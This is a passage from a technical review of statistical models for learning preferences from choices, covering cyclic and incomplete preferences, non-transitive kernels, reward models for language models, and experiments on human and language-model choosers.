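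The third source is the question format. Every pair of cupcakes in the table above is incomparable, so under either the Pareto or the pseudo-rational rule Alice would keep both each time, and there would be no cycle. In a forced choice she must pick exactly one, so she has to decide some other way, perhaps by tossing a coin. Of the almond, date and banana cupcakes from earlier, almond dominates date, and banana is incomparable with both. If Alice tosses a coin whenever banana is on the menu, then one time in four she picks date over banana and banana over almond, which completes a cycle with almond over date.

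The likelihoods misread such data because they treat every pick as a sign of dominance. If we know that Alice tosses a coin between incomparable options, we can write a likelihood that fits the format. She picks x if x dominates y, and half the time if neither dominates. With two utilities, this simplifies to

P(x over y) = [b₁(x, y) + b₂(x, y)] / 2

which is also what we would get if she chose one of her two utilities at random for each question and followed it. Under this formula the probability of a cycle can approach 1/4, compared with 1/64 under the original likelihoods. Much of the penalty for adding a second utility thus comes from a mismatch between the formula and the question.

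### Letting the chooser answer "both"

Benavoli and colleagues tested whether changing the question works better. In a simulation, they gave each item one of two hidden types and drew a random utility for each of the three pairings of types. They produced two sets of answers to the same pairs of items. In the forced version, Alice compared two items using only the utility for their pairing of types, which can create cycles. In the other version, she picked an item only if it was better on all three utilities, and otherwise answered "both".

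Benavoli and colleagues trained their multi-utility choice model on the answers that included "both", and three other models, one that assumed a single utility and two that allowed cycles, on the forced answers. The multi-utility model predicted held-out answers most accurately. Its accuracy rose with the number of utilities up to three, the true number, and then stayed level. They conclude that when inconsistencies come from conflicting utilities, it is better to let people say that they can't compare two options.

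The accuracies are hard to compare, though, because the models were predicting different things. Three independent utilities agree on a pair only one time in four, so a program that always guessed "both" would be right about 75% of the time on the first task, while guessing on forced answers is right 50% of the time. Only the forced answers contain information about which utility Alice uses for each pairing, and we would need that to predict what she will buy when she can buy only one item.

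They also used five real datasets, such as one on 3D printing that records the roughness, strength and elongation of parts made with different printer settings. They treated the three measured outputs as utilities and applied the Pareto rule to pairs of items. For models that can't handle "both", they replaced that answer either with a coin flip or with the item that was better on two of the three outputs. The table shows the share of held-out answers that each model predicted correctly:

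| Dataset | Choice model, "both" allowed | Single utility, majority rule | Single utility, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM (3D printing) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Under the majority rule, the choice model was 4 to 6 percentage points ahead of the single-utility model on four datasets and 2 points behind on Slump. The coin-flip column is a weaker comparison because, if the held-out answers also included coin flips, no model could have predicted those correctly more than half the time.

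The measurements are real, but the choosers were simulated. The Pareto rule generated every answer, so the choice model's assumption was correct by construction. Every menu had two options, so the pseudo-rational likelihood would have given the same results. These results support asking a better question, but they are not evidence of how real people choose.

### Models without utilities

If the data are forced choices that have already been collected, we can drop the assumption of utilities and model the comparison itself. A function q(x, y) is positive if the chooser prefers x and negative if she prefers y, and its size represents the strength of the preference. The only requirement is skew-symmetry, q(x, y) = −q(y, x), so swapping the options reverses the preference. Economists have used such functions since the 1970s. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive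 Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) gives a minimal example of a cycle, with q(x, y) = 1/2, q(y, z) = 1/2 and q(x, z) = −1/2, where the chooser prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

A single utility is the special case q(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). To learn q with a Gaussian process, we need a kernel for pairs of options. There are two standard choices, both built from an ordinary kernel k for single options:

| | Transitive kernel | Non-transitive kernel |
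|---|---|---|
| Covariance of q(x, y) and q(x′, y′) | k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′) | k(x, x′)k(y, y′) − k(x, y′)k(y, x′) |
| Is q skew-symmetric? | Always | Always |
| Does q(a, b) + q(b, c) equal q(a, c)? | Always | Not in general |
| Prior chance of a cycle among three unrelated options | 0 | 25% |
| The same, for options one length-scale apart | 0 | About 6.5% |

The transitive kernel follows from putting a Gaussian process on u, so it gives the same model as the probit likelihood with one utility. The non-transitive kernel multiplies similarities instead of adding them, so one comparison helps predict another only if each option in the first is similar to its counterpart in the second. For example, knowing that Alice prefers an almond cupcake to a banana one helps predict her choices between other almond and banana cupcakes, but helps little with almond against cocoa.

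The last two rows of the table follow from the covariances. If three options are unrelated, so that k is 1 for an option with itself and 0 otherwise, the non-transitive kernel makes their three comparisons independent. Learning that a beats b and b beats c then leaves the chance that a beats c at 50%, whereas the transitive kernel raises it to 100%. A program that allows cycles therefore has to learn from data what it could otherwise have inferred. It has less to learn when the options are similar, because even the non-transitive prior makes cycles among them unlikely.

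*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* introduced the existing non-transitive kernel into Gaussian process models of preference. The paper proves that if k is flexible enough, the model can approximate any bounded, continuous skew-symmetric function that goes to zero at infinity. In simulations with 30 items, the single-utility model lost accuracy as the number of hidden item types rose from one to five, while the non-transitive model's accuracy stayed roughly stable. With only one type, and therefore no cycles, the single-utility model did better on sparse data.

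The paper also reports results on four real datasets, again as shares of held-out outcomes predicted correctly:

| Data | Non-transitive kernel | Single utility | Logistic regression on both items' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 contests between male chameleons | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 100 contests between male flat lizards | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| American football, 19 seasons | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
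| Citations between 1,025 papers | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The non-transitive model beat the single-utility one on all four, though the difference for the lizards was not statistically significant. According to the paper, this is evidence that real preferences often don't fit a single ranking.

The logistic regression gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. Its training data contained every contest in both orders, so the best fit gives the two animals' features the same weights with opposite signs. Its score is then w·x − w·y, the difference between two values of a single linear utility, which can't produce cycles. This transitive model predicted 71% of the chameleon contests and did best of all the models on football. The other single-utility model was barely better than chance on both datasets, but that must have had a cause other than transitivity, such as a poor fit to a small dataset.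 For the chameleons, allowing cycles improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points (from 71% to 78%), not 27 (from 51% to 78%). Also, none of these datasets records people's choices between products or policies.

### What a single score makes of a cycle

Most systems that learn from pairwise choices still assume a single utility. Developers of language models typically train a reward model, which scores responses, with the Bradley–Terry formula:

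P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

This is the probit likelihood with a logistic curve in place of the normal one, and r is the score. If Alice's picks form a perfect cycle and we ask about each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, as with the probit.

If we ask about some pairs more often than others, the fit returns a ranking, and the ranking depends on our questions. Suppose we ask about a pair m times, Alice always answers according to the cycle, and the fitted model gives her actual pick a probability of p. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero shows that m(1 − p), the number of "wrong" answers that the model expects, must be the same for all three pairs. A pair that we ask about ten times as often therefore gets a tenth of the error rate. The scores must also add up consistently around the cycle, and together these conditions give:

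| Times we ask about a–b, b–c, c–a | Fitted probability of Alice's actual picks | Inferred ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | All equal |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.40 | a, c, b |
| 10, 1, 1 | 0.92, 0.22, 0.22 | a, c, b |
| 1, 10, 1 | 0.22, 0.92, 0.22 | b, a, c |
| 1, 1, 10 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.92 | c, b, a |

Alice behaves the same way in every row, but any of the three options can rank first. In the third row, the model gives b only a 22% chance of being chosen over c, although she picks b every time. Multiplying all the counts by a thousand would change only the program's confidence. If we never asked her to choose between c and a, the data would look consistent, with a ranked first and c last.

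We can separate what a single score captures from what it leaves out. Write the strength of each preference as log-odds, the logarithm of P(x over y) / P(y over x), and suppose that these are 3 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for c over a. Under Bradley–Terry, the strengths around any loop must add up to zero. Here they add up to 6, so we subtract a third of that from each:

| Preference | Strength | Utility part | Cyclic part |
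|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b over c | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| c over a | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The utility part comes from a score of 1/3 for a and c and −2/3 for b. Each score is the option's average strength against all the options, counting itself as zero, and the same rule applies with more options. This split is a simple case of a Hodge decomposition. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 2 for the utility part and 12 for the cyclic part, add up to 14, the total for the original strengths. One score per option therefore accounts for one seventh of the pattern.

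The simple averages work only if we know the strength for every pair and give each pair equal weight. Otherwise the scores come from a weighted least-squares fit and depend on which questions we ask, as the Bradley–Terry scores do.

### Preference models for language models that allow cycles

Some recent reward models allow cyclic preferences. The general preference model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), represents each response as a vector and computes a skew-symmetric score from each pair of vectors. In two dimensions, this score is the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle between them. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.70. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which one coordinate is the reward and the other is constant.

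*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a limit of this flexibility. The two-dimensional model can't represent three mediocre responses that form a cycle together with a fourth that is better than all of them. A vector can beat only those on one side of the line along which it points, and the cycle's vectors surround the origin, so some of them lie on the other side. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number there is some cycle for which the model can't represent an overall winner.

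Their remedy is to build the decomposition into the model, which adds a Bradley–Terry reward to a cyclic score. On artificial data with a cycle and a dominant response, this hybrid learned faster than the general model with four dimensions and ended with higher accuracy. They also trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs of responses with the better one marked, and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model has to find the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy, using the better of two sizes for each of the models that allow cycles:

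| Base language model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Allowing cycles without a separate reward brought almost no gain, while the hybrid gained one or two points over Bradley–Terry. Huang and colleagues emphasize the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, where its larger version scored 74.51% and both rivals scored 73.53%. Those percentages match 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102, a difference of one question.

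RewardBench 2 also can't show whether the cyclic part captures real cycles, because its questions have right answers. The extra parameters may just help the model fit an ordinary ranking. If the model separated the ranking from the cyclic part completely, the vectors would average to zero, but in one trained hybrid they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some of the ranking.

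When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response, so the language model also needs a new rule for what to produce. Huang and colleagues train it towards a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time. For three responses in a symmetric cycle, the model would give each one a third of the time.

### Is it better to model the cause?

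Benavoli and Azzimonti include the non-transitive kernel in their tutorial but advise against using it by default. They argue that modeling the causes of apparent irrationality, such as noise or conflicting utilities, is more insightful and more accurate than assuming that a person is simply irrational.

The tutorial's evidence for the claim about accuracy is limited. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated Alice's comfort at different temperatures and humidities and trained three models on 130 comparisons. The single-utility model predicted 95% of new comparisons correctly, against 86% for a standard Gaussian process classifier and 85% for a small neural network. It also correctly predicted every comparison that followed by transitivity from two others in the data, while the other two models got 94% of these right. But Alice had a single utility in this simulation, so there was no irrationality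 to explain, and they did not test the non-transitive kernel.

Chawla and colleagues tested this more directly on language models. They gave seven open-weight models forced choices between pairs drawn from 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should kill, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked about every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. If the answers come from a single ranking with independent noise, a model that picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time should pick i over k at least 80% of the time. The answers broke this condition more than such noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

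They then fitted a mixture model that attributes the inconsistency to a language model having up to five rankings, each with its own noise, and drawing one of them for every answer. On held-out pairs, the mixture predicted as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and half-lives. This supports the tutorial's position, since several consistent rankings can explain much of what looks like inconsistency.

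The support is only partial. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to essentially one ranking even though the test had found significant violations, so something other than several rankings must explain those violations. The extra rankings also don't necessarily represent values. For city sizes, one model placed Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and add that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors correlated across comparisons.

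A mixture also can't explain every cycle. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three picks in a cycle, so the probabilities that a mixture gives to the three picks add up to at most 2. Their product is then at most (2/3)³, about 0.30. We can compare this with the other models:

| Model | Highest probability of one cycle |
|---|---|
| One utility with independent errors | 0.125 |
| Two utilities, rational or pseudo-rational likelihood | 0.016 |
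| Any mixture of rankings, drawn afresh for each question | 0.30 |
| Two-argument function | Approaches 1 |

If Alice reverses each pick about a third of the time, a mixture of the three rankings in the cupcake table describes her choices perfectly. If she repeats the same cycle ten times without exception, as the majority rule implies, the two-argument function gives her answers a probability about 190,000 times higher than the best mixture can. A model of majority voting would do just as well and also explain why she answers as she does, but none of the tutorial's nine models uses that rule. Modeling the cause therefore helps only when someone has written down a model of the right cause. Until then, the non-transitive kernel can still predict her next answer.

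Evidence from household spending also suggests that mixtures are not enough. Youmbi analysed the UK Family Expenditure Survey and found evidence against the hypothesis that every household has transitive preferences, even if those preferences can differ freely between households. The data were consistent with his alternative, which uses two-argument functions, but that alternative is harder to reject because it allows more patterns of behaviour.

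In *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) raise a more basic problem, which is that choice frequencies alone can't reveal whether a person's preferences are transitive. They consider people whose non-transitive preferences determine how often they pick each option, and assume, roughly, that they pick an option more often when it improves. They prove that a transitive model can produce exactly the same frequencies. In that model, a person gives each option a fixed value but incurs a penalty that depends on how she spreads her picks. An analyst would need other data, such as response times, to tell which model is right. But Fosgerau and Rehbeck analyse one menu at a time, so the penalty may differ between menus. The transitive model can then match a cycle by using a different penalty for each pair, in which case it doesn't predict choices in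 one pair from choices in the others.

Even if we knew that Alice alternates between rankings, we may not be able to identify which ones from her pairwise choices. If she follows the ranking a, b, c half the time and its reverse the other half, she picks each member of every pair 50% of the time. The same is true if she alternates between a, c, b and its reverse, or if she is indifferent and tosses a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a similar general result, that identifying the different preferences within a group of people requires rankings of at least three responses. Here, we can distinguish the three cases by having Alice choose one option from {a, b, c}, because she never picks b in the first case, never picks c in the second, and picks each option a third of the time if she is indifferent.

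## Do people and AI systems choose in these ways?

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated choosers that followed a rule the researchers had picked. Evidence about real choosers comes from three kinds of research. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether people's choices form cycles, economists have more recently begun to let participants keep several options, and a growing number of studies fit utilities to language models' answers.

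### Cycles in people's choices

The best-known evidence for cycles comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In 1969 he offered students five gambles that ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. A person may ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles is harder to ignore, so she may take the better chance there. These choices form a cycle. Tversky screened 18 students, selected eight who seemed likely to show the pattern, and asked them about every pair 20 times. He concluded that some of them violated transitivity systematically.

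People often change their answer when they see the same pair of options again, so Tversky had to define transitivity in terms of choice frequencies. Under his definition, someone who picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, must also pick a over c at least half the time. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) explains that his conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference.

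In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to the condition itself. Someone who draws one of several transitive rankings for each answer, as in the cupcake example, can violate it without ever holding a cyclic preference. They instead test whether any mixture of rankings could produce the observed frequencies. Under such a mixture, the probabilities of three picks that form a cycle add up to at most 2. With five or fewer options, as in Tversky's experiment, frequencies that respect this limit for every three options always fit some mixture. After reconsidering Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, they concluded that many of the datasets are consistent with transitive preferences.

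This test can miss real cycles. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on half of all days, and has the opposite preferences on the others. She picks each option in a pair half the time, so she passes the test even though her preferences are cyclic every day. To detect the cycles, we would need to compare her answers to all three pairs on the same day. We would also need to ask each question twice in a session to estimate how often she makes mistakes, because a few mistakes can look like a cycle. Several teams, including Birnbaum and Gutierrez, have repeated Tversky's experiment, and few of their participants showed the pattern he described.

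Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, are more sympathetic to Tversky. They reviewed six replications and fitted a model in which people compare two gambles one attribute at a time and add up the differences, possibly giving small differences less weight than their size warrants. Depending on these weights, the model predicts either transitive or cyclic preferences. It fitted most individuals very well, and many of them predictably violated Tversky's condition. This does not refute Regenwetter and colleagues, because a mixture of rankings can violate that condition too.

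With one utility, the probit likelihood always gives the better option a probability above one half, so it implies Tversky's condition. It therefore cannot reproduce the choices of anyone who violates the condition, whether she has cyclic preferences or several rankings.

Perfect consistency is rare when people have many opportunities to contradict themselves. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at changing prices. Only 20 of them made choices that exactly maximise some utility. Most of the others came close, and at least 68% of all participants wasted no more than a tenth of their budget through inconsistent choices. Because the test assumes no particular utility or error model, it can't distinguish slips from preferences that no utility describes.

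### Experiments that let people keep several options

Some of the inconsistency in these experiments may come from requiring people to pick exactly one option. In the supplement to *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) compared people who had to pick a product from every menu with people who could postpone the choice at a cost. Among those who had to choose, 73 of 130 (56%) never picked x over y from one menu and y over x from another, compared with 155 of 215 (72%) among those who could postpone.

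Part of this difference could be automatic, because someone who skips the hard menus has fewer chances to contradict herself. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) checked for this in its gift-card experiment. The 138 participants described earlier had to choose something from each of 50 menus, while a second group of 135 could postpone choosing for a small fee. In the second group, 17 people were perfectly consistent whenever they did choose, compared with 5 in the first. Gerasimou then simulated random choices from the menus on which each participant had chosen. These simulated choices were almost never perfectly consistent, so skipping menus does not explain the difference.

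*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. In a forced comparison, an answer that someone gives out of indifference or inner conflict looks the same as a decisive judgment.

Gerasimou's participants could tick several gift cards, so he could also test the Pareto rule, which economists call undominated choice. He measured how far each person's choices were from the closest prediction of each rule. For each menu, the distance is 0 if the predicted and actual sets are the same, 1 if they have nothing in common, and between 0 and 1 if they partly overlap. He counted a rule as a good description of a person's choices if these distances totaled 5 or less over the 50 menus. No simulated random chooser had a total below 13.9 for any rule.

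| Best description within this limit | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| One utility, with ties allowed | 61 | 30 |
| Pareto rule | 16 | 7 |
| Choose if one option is at least as good as all others, otherwise postpone | 0 | 37 |
| None of these | 61 | 61 |
| Total | 138 | 135 |

The Pareto rule best described 23 of the 273 people, but fitted none of them perfectly. Gerasimou resolved ties in favour of a single utility, which is reasonable because the Pareto rule with one utility is equivalent to maximising that utility. In the group that had to choose, the Pareto rule best described 14 people in the first half of the experiment, and a single utility best described them in the second. They may have worked out what they wanted as they went along, in which case the several utilities we would infer from their early choices represent temporary uncertainty rather than lasting values.

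He did not test the pseudo-rational rule, which might describe some of the people in the fourth row. Whether we need it depends on how often people break Expansion while satisfying Chernoff and Aizerman. Someone who satisfies all three conditions fits the Pareto rule, and someone who breaks Chernoff or Aizerman fits neither rule.

### How often does Expansion fail on its own?

The most suitable data come from an experiment in Paris, reported in *Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021). Participants chose among four short paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, memorising letters and copying letters. They saw all 11 menus of two or more tasks and could keep as many tasks as they liked from each. At the end, a computer drew one menu and then one of the tasks the participant had kept from it, which she had to perform.

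Each person answered the 11 menus once without a bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent for keeping more tasks. The bonus encourages people to keep all the tasks they consider equally good, but it can also lead them to keep a slightly worse one. Even without the bonus, they kept both tasks in 31% of the pairs.

Bouacida tested several rules on 180 participants. The last three rules in the table below assume that a person has one utility and keeps every task whose utility is within a tolerance of the best on the menu. The final column gives the probability that random answers would fit the rule.

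| Rule | Fits without bonus | Fits with 1-cent bonus | Chance of a random fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility, with ties allowed | 44% | 40% | 0.0003% |
| Pareto rule | 45% | 42% | 0.0008% |
| Tolerance that never shrinks when the menu grows | 57% | 57% | 0.07% |
| Tolerance that varies freely between menus | 82% | 91% | 1.4% |
| Tolerance that also depends on the tasks compared | 88% | 96% | 7.3% |

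Allowing several utilities under the Pareto rule raises the share of participants explained by only one or two percentage points over a single utility. The rules at the bottom explain a much larger share. They are more flexible, but flexibility can't be the whole explanation, since the last rule would fit only 7% of random choosers.

Neither Bouacida nor Gerasimou reports how many people break Expansion while satisfying Chernoff and Aizerman. We can set an upper limit from the table by ruling out two groups:

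- People who fit the third rule satisfy Expansion. If a task is close enough to the best on each of two menus, it is also close enough to the best on the merged menu, where the tolerance is at least as large. This rules out 57% of the participants.
- People who satisfy Chernoff fit the last rule. That rule requires only that each menu contain some task that the person keeps from it and from every smaller menu that includes the task. Under Chernoff, every task that she keeps has this property. This rules out the 12% who do not fit the last rule without the bonus, and the 4% who do not fit it with the bonus.

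The pseudo-rational rule is therefore needed for at most 31% of participants without the bonus and 39% with it, and possibly for none. Participants had many ways to show the pattern. Of the roughly 26 million possible ways to answer the 11 menus, 485 satisfy Chernoff and Aizerman, and 266 of those break Expansion. Bouacida (2024) has published the individual choices, so someone could calculate the exact count.

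The same table shows that many people fit neither the Pareto nor the pseudo-rational rule. At least 12% of participants without the bonus, and 15% with it, fit the third rule but not the Pareto rule. They satisfy Expansion, so they must break Chernoff or Aizerman. Adding the people who do not fit even the last rule brings the share outside both rules to at least 24% without the bonus and 19% with it. Some of them may just have made a mistake, since one slip in 11 menus is enough to fail.

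An exact count would still not show why people break Expansion. Suppose someone has a single utility, which is 10 for a and b and 9 for c. From a menu of two, she keeps every option within 2 points of the best, but from a menu of three, she keeps only those within half a point. She therefore keeps both options from every pair, but only a and b from the full menu. The pseudo-rational chooser in our earlier example, who has two conflicting utilities, makes the same choices. A program using the pseudo-rational likelihood would wrongly infer that this person's values conflict.

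### When a third option changes the choice

Both likelihoods assume that an option's utility does not depend on the other options available. Marketing researchers have described two effects that contradict this. In the attraction effect, people become more likely to pick an option when a similar but worse one is added. In the compromise effect, they become more likely to pick an option when a new one makes it the middle of the range.

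Suppose Alice picks banana (3 for taste, 8 for softness) over almond (9 and 2). The baker then adds yesterday's almond cupcake, with 8 for taste and 1 for softness. Fresh almond dominates it but banana does not, and Alice now picks the fresh almond. For the compromise effect, suppose she picks almond over cocoa (5 and 5), but switches to cocoa when banana joins the menu. In both cases she picks an option from the larger menu that she rejected from the smaller one, which violates the Chernoff condition. Cocoa is also the compromise option, which a pseudo-rational chooser would reject.

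We can calculate how badly the likelihoods fit the attraction effect. Alice keeps one cupcake each time, so the rational and pseudo-rational likelihoods are the same. Let t be the model's probability that banana beats fresh almond under a particular utility.

1. Her first pick contributes a factor of t for that utility.
2. Her second pick requires fresh almond to beat banana, which contributes 1 − t, and also to beat the old almond, which contributes at most 1.
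3. The product t(1 − t) is never more than 1/4.

The likelihood of the two picks is therefore at most 1/4 with one utility and 1/16 with two. It gets closest to this limit when the model assigns almond and banana equal values on every utility. As with cycles, the program attributes a systematic pattern to indifference and chance, and adding utilities makes the fit worse.

Alice might instead keep both almond and banana at first, and then keep only the fresh almond when an old one is also on offer, because she favours the fresh one by comparison. This satisfies Chernoff but breaks Aizerman, because banana becomes acceptable again when the baker removes the old almond, which she had rejected. The likelihood of these two choices is at most 1/4 under either formula, however many utilities we use.

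Experiments on these effects often show each menu to a separate group of people, so they do not observe any individual switching. A rise in an option's share when another option is added can still be informative, because it cannot happen if each person chooses by a fixed ranking, even if rankings differ between people. The added option may take picks from an existing one, but it cannot move that option up anyone's ranking. Both likelihoods also rule out such a rise for single picks, since each extra rival multiplies an option's probability by another number below 1.

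Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the attraction effect may be restricted to products whose features are all given as numbers, like the cupcakes in our table. In their studies, the effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw the quality of a hotel room in a photograph. It is therefore a bigger concern for an analyst who learns from choices between tables of specifications in a web shop than for one who learns from what people eat.

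One response is to let an option's utility depend on the menu. Benavoli and colleagues cite *Learning context-dependent choice functions* (2022), in which Pfannschmidt and colleagues train two kinds of neural network to do this. One scores an option against the others on the menu and averages the results. The other summarizes the whole menu, then scores each option using that summary. Both can handle menus of any size, and the order of the options does not affect the scores.

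An example shows how such a model reproduces the attraction effect. Banana has a basic score of 5.5 and fresh almond has a basic score of 5, and each option gains 1 point for every other option on the menu that it dominates. Banana wins when only these two are available. Adding the old almond, which fresh almond dominates, raises fresh almond's score to 6, so fresh almond wins. The model can give both picks a probability close to 1.

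With this flexibility, we can no longer say whether Alice likes almond better than banana without also saying what else is on offer. The last tolerance rule in Bouacida's table is a compromise that keeps the same utility on every menu and lets the menu affect only the tolerance. Bouacida notes that this rule can describe attraction effects.

### Language models as choosers

Researchers who study the preferences of language models usually ask about pairs and fit one utility. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with a version of Thurstone's model in which the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and both can differ between outcomes:

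P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Mazeika and colleagues tested this utility model by checking how well it predicted the choices and how often the choices formed cycles. Larger language models had fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities described their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of coherent value systems.

Other papers have adopted the method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compares all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten answers per pair, and measures coherence by the accuracy of the fitted utilities. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checks accuracy on held-out pairs before further tests, and all 28 of its fits exceed a threshold of 85%.

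An accuracy of 85% is compatible with many cycles. Suppose that a fitted ranking predicts the preferred option correctly in a share p of the pairs, and that the exceptions fall at random. Three options form a cycle in two cases:

- The ranking is right about both neighbouring pairs and wrong about the first and last option, which has probability p²(1 − p).
- It is wrong about both neighbouring pairs and right about the first and last option, which has probability (1 − p)²p.

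These add up to p(1 − p), which is about 13% when p is 0.85. If the preferences were random, 25% of the triples would form cycles, so a model can pass the threshold with about half as many cycles as chance would produce. High accuracy shows that a utility is a useful summary of the answers, but it is weak evidence that a utility produced them.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, test the assumption more directly. They gave five language models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as physical harm or disloyalty, and asked which was morally worse. There were six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, and each set appeared in two orders. This gave 12 tests per language model and 60 in total. Instead of sampling answers, they read off the probability that the language model gave to each answer. They then checked three conditions:

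| Condition | Tests passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with at least half of the answers on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking agrees with at least 90% of the answers on every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings produces the probabilities | 13 |

Fewer tests fit a mixture of rankings than a single ranking because the condition for a single ranking considers only which answer is more likely. Suppose a language model picks a over b and b over c with probability 0.9, but a over c with probability only 0.6. The ranking a, b, c meets that condition. But the probabilities of a over b, b over c, and c over a add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, and no mixture of rankings can give a sum above 2.

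This result applies to the Thurstone model, which Wasson and colleagues did not fit. Each time we draw a utility for every outcome, we get a ranking, so the model is a mixture of rankings. The outcome with the higher mean utility is also always more likely to be chosen, so the model implies the first condition too. It can therefore reproduce the probabilities exactly in at most 13 of the 60 tests. A pass-or-fail test does not measure how large the deviations were in the other 47, where fitted utilities might still predict most of the answers.

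The order of the two descriptions made a large difference. When Wasson and colleagues swapped it, 26 of the 30 combinations of language model and severity level gave a different ranking or different violations. In one of them, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven kinds of wrongdoing in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of the six severity levels.

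These effects disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's answers over the severity levels and both orders. Four of the five models then passed the first and third conditions, and their rankings were similar, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study with the same design ranked these two the same way. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single test.

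Averaging can make choices look consistent when they aren't. If a language model always picks whichever description comes first, its average over both orders is 50% for every pair. Those averages perfectly fit both a mixture of rankings and a single utility with ties, even though the content of the descriptions had no influence. Averaging before estimating a utility is useful because it removes an unwanted effect of order. But someone who wants to know whether the language model has a utility should test the two orders separately first.

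The language models in this experiment had to answer without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues point out that language models may reach different conclusions when they can elaborate. Order also explains only part of the inconsistency in answers, since Chawla and colleagues found choices that did not fit a single noisy ranking even when they kept the order and wording the same.

Order effects are a practical problem when developers use a language model to judge other models' responses. Suppose a judge always prefers the first response it sees, and we show it a before b, b before c, and c before a. Its three verdicts form a cycle, regardless of the responses' content. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies this kind of bias as a key cause of cycles and finds that, for stronger judges, showing each pair in both orders reduces cycles more than choosing the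 order at random. When developers rank models by comparing each one with the same baseline, cycles also make the ranking depend on which baseline they use.

The proposed remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This removes the dependence on one baseline, and the resulting rankings agree better with human judgments. However, a single score per model can only average over the cycles, not represent them. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing inconsistent comparisons from the data used to train judges, noting that earlier attempts with six different prompts had brought little improvement. This is sensible if the inconsistencies come from order effects, but if a judge weighs several conflicting criteria, it would discard evidence of the conflict.

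All of these studies of language models use pairs of options, where the rational and pseudo-rational likelihoods agree. They therefore provide no evidence about which likelihood would suit a language model that could keep several options from a larger menu.

A utility that fits a language model's answers well may not predict what the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fits utilities to language models and then describes a test in which the models competed to produce the best piece of work. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The test used 8,400 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one promised an outcome from the top third of the model's fitted ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better entries for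 the outcomes they preferred. The study found a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour in this test.

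## How can one tell from the data which likelihood to use?

To choose between the two likelihoods, an analyst needs menus for which the Pareto and pseudo-rational rules predict different choices. The chooser therefore has to see at least three options and be free to keep several.

### Which menus to show

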